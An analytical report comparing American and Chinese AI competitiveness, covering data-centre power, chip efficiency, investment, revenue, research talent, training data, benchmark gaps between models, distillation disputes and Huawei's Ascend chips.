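With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the same computing power would need only 69 MW, and the electricity bill would be about $68 million a year. Huawei's less efficient chips therefore add roughly $100 million a year to the bill, or about $1,200 per H100e. This extra $100 million is less than 2% of the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates the site cost to build. That estimate is uncertain. It is almost the same per megawatt as the figure for Colossus 2, which suggests that it reflects a standard rate rather than Huawei's actual spending. If the site cost half as much to build, the extra electricity would still cost only about 3% of that amount each year.

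Delaying a data centre costs much more than powering it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that each quarter's delay to a 1 GW data centre costs about $10 billion in revenue. Huang sells the chips, so he has reason to stress the cost of waiting. But a quarter's electricity for such a site would cost only about $175 million at $80 per megawatt-hour, so American developers can afford to pay several times the normal price for power that arrives sooner.

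### Which shortage comes first

Chips limit China more than electricity does. Huawei's expected output for 2026, about 880,000 H100e, would need roughly 2 to 3 GW of IT power if it used as much power per H100e as the chips at Horinger and Wuhu. China added more than 30 times that much coal and gas capacity in 2025. Matching the 14 million or so H100e that the five largest American owners held at the end of 2025 would take only about 30 GW, even with chips as inefficient as those at Horinger. Huawei would need about 16 years to make that many H100e at its 2026 rate.

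Ample power has not helped Huawei build faster, either. Horinger reached 170 MW about 34 months after workers began clearing the land. Colossus 2 reached 946 MW in less than 16 months, even though its builders had to bring in their own generators.

It is less clear whether electricity or chips are the main limit in the United States. Most of the world's new AI compute goes to American sites, and Nvidia's expected 2026 output of 23 million H100e would need about 20 GW before cooling if all of it were as efficient as the chips at Colossus 2. That is a lot for a country that added 53 GW of capacity in 2025, much of it solar panels and batteries. But chips are also scarce, because AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and the IEA expects a shortage of it to last until at least the end of 2027. Some companies may have a grid connection but be waiting for chips, while others have chips but no connection.

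Power could become the main constraint on the US once chip supply improves. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that hardware shortages are expected to ease by late 2027 or early 2028, and that the research firm Gartner warns a lack of power could halt new data centre construction by 2030. The "10x" in the headline overstates the problem because it compares growth rates (19% a year for data centre demand and 2% for the grid), not the amounts of power demanded and supplied.

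Electricity would matter more to China if it had many more chips. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China could power 280 GW of data centres equipped with American hardware, more than double what it projects for the United States. If Chinese chips still need 2.5 times as much electricity for the same computing, using them would cut the computing power to that of about 110 GW of American-equipped data centres. Rhodium Group thinks this would be enough to match the United States, but China would lose most of its advantage.

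China would get the full benefit of its electricity only with more efficient chips, either its own or imported ones, so American export policy affects how much that electricity helps. If Washington let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips in large numbers, and Beijing allowed the imports, those companies could use China's spare power to run them while American buyers were still waiting for electrical transformers.

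## Who has the money, the researchers and the data?

The United States is far ahead in money. Its companies will spend roughly six times as much on AI infrastructure as Chinese companies in 2026, and its two leading developers earn about ten times as much from AI as the six leading Chinese ones. The American lead in researchers is narrower and probably shrinking. Nobody can say with confidence who leads in data, because companies keep their training data secret and no common unit exists for measuring it.

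How large the financial gap looks depends on what one counts:

| What the figure counts | Period | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-related spending | 2026 | $840 billion | $220 billion | 4 |
| AI infrastructure, including Chinese telecoms firms and Huawei | 2026 | about $800 billion | $139 billion | 6 |
| AI revenue of leading developers, at a yearly rate | September 2026 | $105 billion (two firms) | $11 billion (six firms) | 10 |
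| Private investment in AI companies | 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Venture capital for AI | 2025 | $175 billion | $6 billion | 29 |

### Capital spending

Most of the money goes on data centres and the chips inside them. In *Examining China's AI Financing*, Rhodium Group expects Chinese spending of this kind to double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), against about $800 billion in the United States. The credit-rating agency Moody's similarly expects spending of $140 billion to $165 billion by China's leading technology companies and over $785 billion by the six largest American cloud companies, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026).

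A research team affiliated with China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, argues that capital spending by big technology firms is too narrow a measure. China spends one-eighth as much as the United States on that measure, but the team estimates that it spends about a quarter as much when all AI-related spending is counted, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026). The Chinese total consists of $160 billion of capital spending and $60 billion for training and running models. Some of the $60 billion may be double-counted, because a developer that rents chips is paying for hardware that already appears in a cloud company's capital spending. Without the $60 billion, China would be at 19% of the American total, close to Rhodium Group's 17%.

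Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from whether telecoms companies are counted. Rhodium Group includes Huawei and the three big state-owned operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, while a tally of internet companies leaves them out. The operators build phone networks as well as AI data centres, so anyone who includes them has to judge how much of their budgets is for AI.

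A dollar also buys different amounts in the two countries. Moody's notes that land and construction are cheaper in China, but restricted chips cost far more. In November 2026, sellers on Goofish, a Chinese second-hand site, were asking almost $3 million for a server with Nvidia's B300 chips, about eight times the American price, according to a New York Times report relayed by 聯合新聞網's *屋漏偏逢連夜雨 紐時：大陸發展AI雄心正遭遇資金困境*. These are asking prices on a small illicit market, and most Chinese spending goes elsewhere.

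China's spending has been low partly because of its chip shortage. Tencent's capital spending trended lower in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, according to Rhodium Group. When supply improved in 2026, spending jumped, and the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu (the cash left after running costs and investment) fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

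American companies are under similar pressure but can borrow more easily. Free cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, and they raised a net $163 billion of debt in those six months. Chinese AI companies have not yet turned to the bond market, and rely on bank loans and share sales.

Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium Group's study, told the New York Times that these financial limits could matter more than the chip shortage in the long run. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek had never been short of money, but competing has become much more expensive since then. DeepSeek has been seeking outside investors, and the state's main chip fund was invited to take part, according to Caixin Global's *China's tech sector catches AI funding fever* (2026). Chips still seem to be the tighter limit for now,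 but if supply were unlimited, Chinese companies would struggle to pay for all the chips they wanted.

### Investors and the state

The gap is widest in private investment. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts the American total for 2025 at 23 times China's. This covers investments, such as venture capital rounds, in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. A few very large deals dominate the American total. OpenAI's $40 billion round alone was worth more than three times the Chinese total. The investment bank CICC counted only venture capital and found an even wider gap of nearly 30 to one, according to The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026).

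Both ratios exaggerate China's disadvantage. They leave out what Alibaba and Tencent spend from their own profits, and Stanford HAI says its source does not account for Chinese state funding. Much of this funding comes through government guidance funds, which invest public money to earn a return and promote state priorities. These funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

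Adding that money narrows the gap but does not close it. The $184 billion was spread over 24 years, an average of less than $8 billion a year. The funds probably invested much faster towards the end, but even if they had invested four times the average in 2025, the American lead that year would still have been more than six to one. American public money adds little to the US total. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion of federal AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024.

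Larger figures for Chinese state funding often refer to money that has only been promised. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* cites 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) for all guidance funds, but this is committed rather than paid-in capital, and it covers infrastructure and many industries besides AI. Adding up every fund's registered capital may also count the same yuan two or three times, because a national fund puts money into regional funds, which put it into smaller funds that private investors usually run.

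State money also comes with conditions that can reduce its value to a company. Local officials, who change posts every three to five years, want results before they leave and often require companies to reinvest in the area. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals let investors demand their money back, with interest, if the company misses a target such as a stock-market listing. Wang thinks the system wastes a lot of capital but is good at building industries, such as electric vehicles. Such waste has occurred in AI, where many data centres built since 2023 have stood idle or run at only 20% to 30% of capacity.

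State funds and related institutions supplied about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), which summarises Rhodium Group's findings. In chips and servers the state-backed share was 47%, and banks, most of them state-owned, provided another 14%. Washington's trade restrictions have thus pushed state investment towards the part of the industry that they hurt most, while the companies that develop models depend more on the stock market.

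Money was easy to raise in that market for most of 2026. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025, then 179 billion from share listings and private rounds in the first eight months of 2026. American companies raised far more. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion in the first quarter alone, more than ten times the $16.2 billion raised by all Chinese AI start-ups, according to Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, though the two totals come from different datasets. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November raised over $80 billion, nearly twice the 282 billion yuan (about $42 billion) in equity that the whole Chinese AI industry had raised in 2026 up to 21 August.

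### Revenue

China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, Epoch AI estimates. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in September 2026 and OpenAI's at $40 billion, according to 张's summary of the study, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*. ByteDance earned about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Zhipu $1.8 billion, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek about $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion.

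These figures compare individual companies rather than the two countries, and they leave out Google's and Microsoft's AI revenue, which would widen the gap. But the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover fees for access to their models, and both companies also profit from those models indirectly. For example, producers of short online dramas use ByteDance's video model to make their shows cheaply, then buy advertising on Douyin, ByteDance's video app.

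Chinese developers have plenty of users. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, Alibaba's Qwen 170 million and DeepSeek 130 million. Few of them pay, but the same is true of ChatGPT's users. In 2025 about 5% of ChatGPT users paid, compared with 6% of users of MiniMax's apps. Prices differ more. A subscription to Zhipu's chatbot costs about 79 yuan ($12), while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20.

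Open-weight models earn their developers less money because other companies can sell access to them. On 26 August 2026 Zhipu put its GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for models, and published the weights. Twenty days later, 26 competitors were selling access to the model, eight of them at a lower price than Zhipu, and Zhipu's share of the model's use on OpenRouter had dropped from 88% to 22%. Only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models reaches DeepSeek. Revenue therefore understates how widely people use Chinese models, but it does show how little their developers have to spend on the next ones.

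Gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) increase the difference. Rhodium Group estimates them at about 65% for Anthropic and 26% for Zhipu. At September's revenue, Anthropic would have roughly $42 billion a year left for research, salaries and everything else, and Zhipu would have about $0.5 billion.

AI revenue is growing very fast on both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. Zhipu's rose more than twentyfold, from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. Because Zhipu started from such a small base, its growth is weak evidence of whether Chinese developers as a group are catching up.

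### Researchers

Studies of AI talent commonly define a "top" researcher as someone with a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The most widely used count, by the think tank MacroPolo, ends in 2022. Ostrovsky reports that China produced far more of these researchers than the United States. Many of them went to work in America, however, which still employed a larger share than China did. The share working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022.

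NeurIPS authorship is a reasonable test of who does good academic research but a poorer guide to who can build a frontier model. Leading companies keep much of their best work secret, so someone who leaves a university for OpenAI may publish less and drop out of the count. The count also misses most of the engineers who keep large clusters running, and Americans for Responsible Innovation found no good data on how many of them each country has. The count stops in 2022, so it doesn't cover the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT.

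A Stanford analysis found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, had never left China to study or work. A Chinese company can evidently assemble a very strong team without relying on people who trained in America. But DeepSeek is a single, unusually successful company, so its example doesn't show how common such teams are.

The movement of AI talent to the United States has also fallen, by 89%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Most of the people who came earlier are still there, so even a collapse in new arrivals would take years to erode the American lead. The people who no longer come have not necessarily gone to China, since some will have stayed in Europe or India.

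In 2025 the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee on visas for skilled foreign workers. Subodha Kumar, a business professor at Temple University, warned that it could hurt the American industry's ability to innovate and compete. The fee hardly matters for the best-known researchers, because companies have reportedly offered bonuses of up to $100 million. It matters much more to start-ups and universities hiring people early in their careers, the group from which future top researchers come.

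China's recruitment offers are smaller but still large. Americans for Responsible Innovation mentions state-sponsored packages with signing bonuses of more than $400,000, plus housing. China was also projected to produce 77,000 new PhDs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2025, compared with roughly 40,000 in the United States. Relative to population, America trains about twice as many, but the total matters more to companies competing for good researchers. Very few of these graduates will work on AI models in either country, so the PhD figures show little more than the size of the pool.

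### Data

The public web is the main source of text for training language models, and companies in both countries can collect much of it. Chinese companies may have slightly better access, because many Chinese websites block foreign visitors or require a phone number linked to a government ID, while American sites have fewer barriers for Chinese visitors. American developers also face more legal risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation counted at least 47 copyright lawsuits over AI training data in the United States and about five in China. This evidence doesn't show how much useful text is on the restricted Chinese sites.

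China has over a billion internet users, compared with 316 million in the United States, and more than 700 million surveillance cameras. Its government has also given domestic organisations access to sensitive data, including genetic and medical records. But Google, YouTube and Facebook gather data from users in nearly every country, and ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users, more than Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek combined. Records of people asking for help and correcting the answers are probably more useful for developing language models than camera footage, which is mainly useful for recognising faces and objects.

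China's best case for an advantage in data is its factories. The country accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, so its companies have more opportunities to record machines at work, which could be valuable for training robots. But the number of robots is a poor measure of useful data, because many repeat one programmed movement all day and companies may not be saving the recordings.

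Developers increasingly pay for the data they need most. They hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult problems and judge models' answers, and they buy simulated workplaces where models can practise tasks. Mercor, an American company that connects AI developers with these experts, raised $350 million in October 2025 at a valuation of $10 billion. America's financial lead probably gives it an advantage here, though Chinese developers can get some of the benefit cheaply by training on the outputs of American models (distillation).

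A national total of training data would mean little even if companies published the figures. The same web page can appear in an American and a Chinese dataset, and a few thousand well-designed programming problems may improve a model more than billions of words of repetitive text. Claims that either country leads in data therefore rest on indirect signs such as user numbers, each of which reflects only one kind of data.

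### Papers and patents

China leads in both AI publications and patents. The Next Web reports that it accounts for 69.7% of the world's AI patent filings and 23.2% of publications. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* gives 74.2% for patent filings and 17.8% for publications, although both articles cite the same Stanford index. The figures may differ because they cover different years or use different definitions.

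Neither count is a good measure of who can build the best models. A minor improvement and a major invention each produce one patent, and companies can keep a training method secret instead of patenting it. Citations by later patents are a better sign of influence, and American patents receive more than half of them, CIW reports. If China holds 74.2% of patents, the average American patent must receive at least about three times as many citations as the average Chinese one. Part of that difference may reflect age, since older patents have had more time to be cited. Publication counts have a similar weakness, because frontier developers have strong commercial reasons not to publish.

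### Which leads could change

America's financial lead should last at least through 2027. Moody's thinks spending by the six largest American cloud companies could approach $1 trillion that year, while China's leading companies stay below $165 billion. Rhodium Group expects a higher Chinese figure of $193 billion, but the gap in dollars would still grow. The American companies have also signed data-centre leases worth about $1.2 trillion, most of which have not started.

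These commitments could become a burden if AI revenue disappoints, because much of the spending now depends on debt. A commentary summarised in Caixin Global's *America risks an AI bubble while China risks falling behind* (2026) compares the danger to the dot-com crash. A crash would not necessarily help China, whose developers rely on selling shares. The STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, fell by 43% between late July and November 2026. State funding is steadier, but Rhodium Group expects it to keep going mainly to chips rather than to model developers.

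The lead in researchers is more likely to change within a few years. China's share of top researchers more than doubled in three years, even before its developers had much money or international standing. Researchers can also move between countries far faster than a country can build a chip industry. American companies can still offer more computing power and higher pay, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the US government lets foreign researchers in.

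## How far ahead are American AI models?

The best American AI models are roughly half a year ahead of the best Chinese ones. Most published estimates fall between three and nine months, though a popular ranking based on users' votes shows hardly any gap. The lead is small given that the US has about seven times as much AI compute and far more money. Chinese developers stay close partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), but researchers disagree about how much this helps.

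### What the gap looks like on different tests

| What the estimate compares | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Users' votes on each country's best model | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| A broad index, Chinese models of every kind | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| The same index, open-weight models only | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| A different broad index, best open-weight model | December 2026 | about 3 months |
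| Hacking tests, best open-weight model | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly, open-weight models | September 2026 | about 7 months |

The votes come from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and pick the better one. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, takes the 2.7% from Stanford HAI's index, which also found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. The percentage means little because Arena scores work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two players matters. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage without changing anything else. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the scores as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. By the usual chess formula, users would prefer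 the American model about 56% of the time. Votes are a poor test of hard technical work, because few voters can tell which of two long programs contains a hidden bug.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Every top-scoring model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. For open-weight models since January 2026, it puts the average gap at four months.

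Many estimates of China's position use open-weight models as a stand-in, because most leading Chinese developers publish their weights. This can make China look further behind than it is, since some strong Chinese models are closed. The open-weight average here is smaller than the average for Chinese models mainly because the two cover different periods. The choice of models cannot explain the difference, because the best open-weight models of 2026 have been Chinese, so the best Chinese model overall must be at least as good.

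The same set of scores can put the lag at four months or at about seven. The four-month lag corresponds to eight points on the index, but Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points takes about seven months. The estimates differ because American progress comes in jumps, so a Chinese model can match an American release from four months earlier and still trail the newest one by much more than four months of average progress.

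The date of the comparison matters for the same reason. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index soon after its release in July 2026, but ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). Using Artificial Analysis scores, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculated that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December. But the gap in scores had widened since July, when the best American model led K3 by only three points, 60 to 57. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap grew partly because Artificial Analysis had switched to harder questions and partly because of a burst of American releases.

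### Old tests, private tests and unreleased models

Benchmarks lose their value as models improve. In 2023 the tests that separated the leading models included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, as SemiAnalysis recounts. Once every leading model gets nearly all the questions right, such a test shows a tie whatever the real difference. Developers can also train for public tests and choose which results to publish. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for K3, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

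Private tests are harder to prepare for, and some of them show a larger gap. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles with mostly unpublished questions, the leading Chinese models of early 2026 scored below the American frontier models of July 2025. But Willison (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked K3, a Chinese model, second only to Fable 5 on a private test of long office tasks. Chinese models therefore seem to be weaker at particular skills rather than at private tests in general.

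Hacking is one of those skills. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment of K3 by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, used a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Models score higher the closer they get to a working attack. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5.

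The assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users cannot do, and the simulated network had no defenders. The gap also looks less dramatic when measured in months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Zhipu's later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. American models have improved at hacking so quickly that a model half a year behind can fail at tasks the leading models complete in half their attempts.

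All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason, which would bring it to about nine months. The two months are a personal estimate that nobody outside the companies can check.

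### From 16 times the compute to a 13-month lead

The Institute for Progress estimated how large the American lead should be. According to ChinaTalk's description of the analysis, the institute estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on past gains in capability from added compute, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates, partly from experiments that DeepSeek ran with its R1 model, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. That leaves about 6.5 months, close to the gap that Epoch AI measures.

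Sixteen is four doublings, so the estimate implies that each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months:

lead in months = log<sub>2</sub>(compute ratio) × months per doubling

The result changes a good deal with the two inputs:

| Compute ratio | Months per doubling | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation wins back half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.25 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 7 | 3.25 | 9 months | 4.5 months |
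| 100 | 3.25 | 22 months | 11 months |
| 16 | 2.9 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 16 | 2 | 8 months | 4 months |

The first alternative uses the sevenfold gap in total AI compute instead of the gap between leading developers. The formula depends on how many times compute must double to close the gap, so even a hundredfold advantage would not produce a lead of many years.

The last two rows use rates from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which estimates how fast the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. One method gives a halving every two months and another every 2.9 months. If the requirement halves every two months, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute could match today's best model in eight months. The rate is very uncertain. MIRI's forecast for the next year has an 80% interval from a twofold to a 200-fold fall in the compute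 required. At those rates, a 16-fold compute advantage would amount to a lead of anywhere from about six months to four years. The faster rates may already include some gains from distillation, since many of the later models learned from the outputs of earlier ones.

The Institute for Progress itself published rather different numbers a few months earlier. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) put the American compute advantage at about tenfold and the actual lead at about eight months. They cited an American industry estimate that stopping distillation might add another seven months. That implies a lead of about 15 months without distillation, longer than in the later analysis despite a smaller compute advantage.

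The close match with the observed gap is weaker support than it appears. If compute gives American models a 13-month lead and distillation shortens it by 6.5 months, those two effects already explain the gap without any help from Chinese efficiency gains, published research or anything else that benefits a follower. If those other factors are worth a few months, then either distillation is worth less than 6.5 months or the compute advantage is worth more than 13.

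### How much does distillation help?

Distillation has many legitimate uses (CNAS, 2026), and developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. American companies object when competitors distil their models, which breaches the companies' terms of service. In testimony to the US Senate, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes this as a contractual violation (Toner, 2026).

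The technique is useful to companies with few chips because developers now train their best models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. American developers spend more than half their compute on such methods, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A competitor that collects the successful answers can learn from them without spending compute on the failed attempts. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a maths test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. But this was a small model learning from a much stronger one by the same developer, so the result is a poor guide to how much Kimi K3 would gain from Claude.

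In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It said MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them, mainly on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software with little supervision. By September Anthropic had reported that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

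China's embassy called the claims that Moonshot had used distillation attacks and restricted American chips "entirely unfounded", Heffernan reports. Several leading Chinese developers also dispute that distillation explains their progress. Most of the evidence comes from American companies' own records, which outsiders cannot examine. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but they could also have learned to do so from chatbot text on the public web.

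A ban at ByteDance suggests that the accusations have some basis. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its AI division from distilling any outside model, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. He would have had little reason to do so if nobody there had been distilling models or planning to. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased Zhang as saying that distillation merely replicates what Claude can already do, so it could narrow the gap but would hardly let a company pull ahead.

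Several researchers think the importance of distillation is exaggerated. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says that outputs from frontier models give a new reasoning model a very good start, but are not the main reason for Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the benefits vary greatly from one skill to another and are largest where a developer has not yet built its own training process. Much of the use is fairly routine, such as cleaning up existing training data. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, describes a Chinese team that tried local data vendors and found their work too poor to use. For such developers, distillation partly replaces data they cannot buy.

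Saif Khan, however, told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan co-wrote the Institute for Progress's August study, so his claim is not independent support for the institute.

Better evidence may come from the companies' attempts to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect large-scale collection of outputs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90% to 99% less data, though it expects some to get around these measures. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Coding is especially hard to protect because a model often edits and tests code on the customer's own computer.

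If distillation keeps Chinese models six months closer to American ones, the new barriers to it should make them fall noticeably further behind in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has allegedly delayed releases for lack of chips and that DeepSeek is struggling with the barriers to distillation. It suggests that the gap could grow to nine months. Because the US restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips at almost the same time as the barriers appeared, it will be difficult to say how much of any change each restriction caused.

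### How else a developer with less compute can keep up

Reproducing an advance takes fewer resources than making it first, because a developer that knows a method works can skip the experiments that failed, even if the inventor has published few details. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Several developers likewise built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first one, o1. Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs.

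Waiting also makes training data cheaper. American developers pay a premium for new datasets and simulated workplaces, and the vendors often sell the same products more widely a few months later. ChinaTalk gives a hypothetical example of a company that waits, pays a tenth of the original price and spends the savings on something else.

Chinese developers have made important discoveries of their own, particularly in efficiency. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, for example, compresses the information a model must keep in memory while it writes an answer. Brookings argues that distillation cannot fully explain Chinese progress, given published innovations like this one. But publishing these methods limits the advantage they give Chinese developers, because American developers can adopt them and have more compute to run them on.

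China can also narrow the gap by pooling its compute, because America's chips are divided among many companies. Chinese and American training runs can therefore be closer in size than the two countries' total compute would suggest. AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and did not use all of it for AI, while DeepSeek had barely 1%.

### What compute buys besides the best model

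In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (ChinaTalk, April 2025), Lennart Heim argued that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than a single training run. A country with fewer chips can still produce an excellent flagship model, but it will have trouble building many such models and serving them to hundreds of millions of people.

Researchers at Chinese companies are less free to try new ideas because chips are scarce, according to Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. This makes it harder for China to overtake the US, since distillation and copying can only reproduce what someone else has already done. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it closed the gap between imitation and originality.

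Chinese laboratory leaders made similar points at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, said that Chinese open-weight releases had led some people to think China had overtaken the United States, when the gap might be widening. Epoch AI measured the lag for open-weight models at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, only a small increase. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American developers could devote enormous amounts of compute to the next generation of research, while Chinese developers used most of theirs to meet customers' demand. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at no more than 20%.

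## How good are China's AI chips?

China's most advanced AI chip, Huawei's Ascend 950DT, does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's four-year-old H100, but moves data to and from memory slightly faster. That makes it much more competitive for running models than for training them. Leading Chinese developers increasingly run their models on Huawei's chips but still train them mostly on Nvidia's.

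### Chip against chip

| Chip | Available from | Arithmetic speed (petaFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.75 (16-bit) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | over $16,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 (8-bit), 2 (4-bit) | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | about $12,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 (8-bit), 2 (4-bit) | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | over $37,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1 (16-bit), 2 (8-bit) | 80 GB | 3.3 TB/s | $44,000 at launch |
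| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13.5 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | about $40,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 35 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | unknown |

Most of these figures are manufacturers' specifications collected by Epoch AI. The Ascend prices come from a September 2026 report by Reuters. A chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it uses. Halving their length in bits roughly doubles how many calculations the chip can do per second, but loses some accuracy. DeepSeek trains its models with 8-bit numbers, and the newest chips can also use 4-bit ones.

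A chip's arithmetic speed depends mainly on its logic dies. The Ascend 950 has two, with a total of about 800 square millimetres of silicon, 40% less than the 910C. SMIC's 7 nm-class process also fits far fewer transistors into that area than TSMC's newest processes would. US export rules rate a chip by multiplying its speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, and on that measure the 950 is about a third less powerful than the 910C. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, saw the drop as a possible sign that Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful AI chips in quantity. Huawei did get slightly more speed out of each square millimetre, though. The 950 also handles 8-bit and 4-bit formats that the 910C lacks, so it can be faster for models that use them.

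Memory bandwidth depends much less on transistor size. The four stacks of HBM beside the 950DT's logic dies together supply 4 terabytes (TB) per second, compared with 3.3 for the H100. A designer using an old manufacturing process can therefore match a better-equipped rival on bandwidth if it can get good memory. Huawei says it designed this memory itself but hasn't said who makes it.

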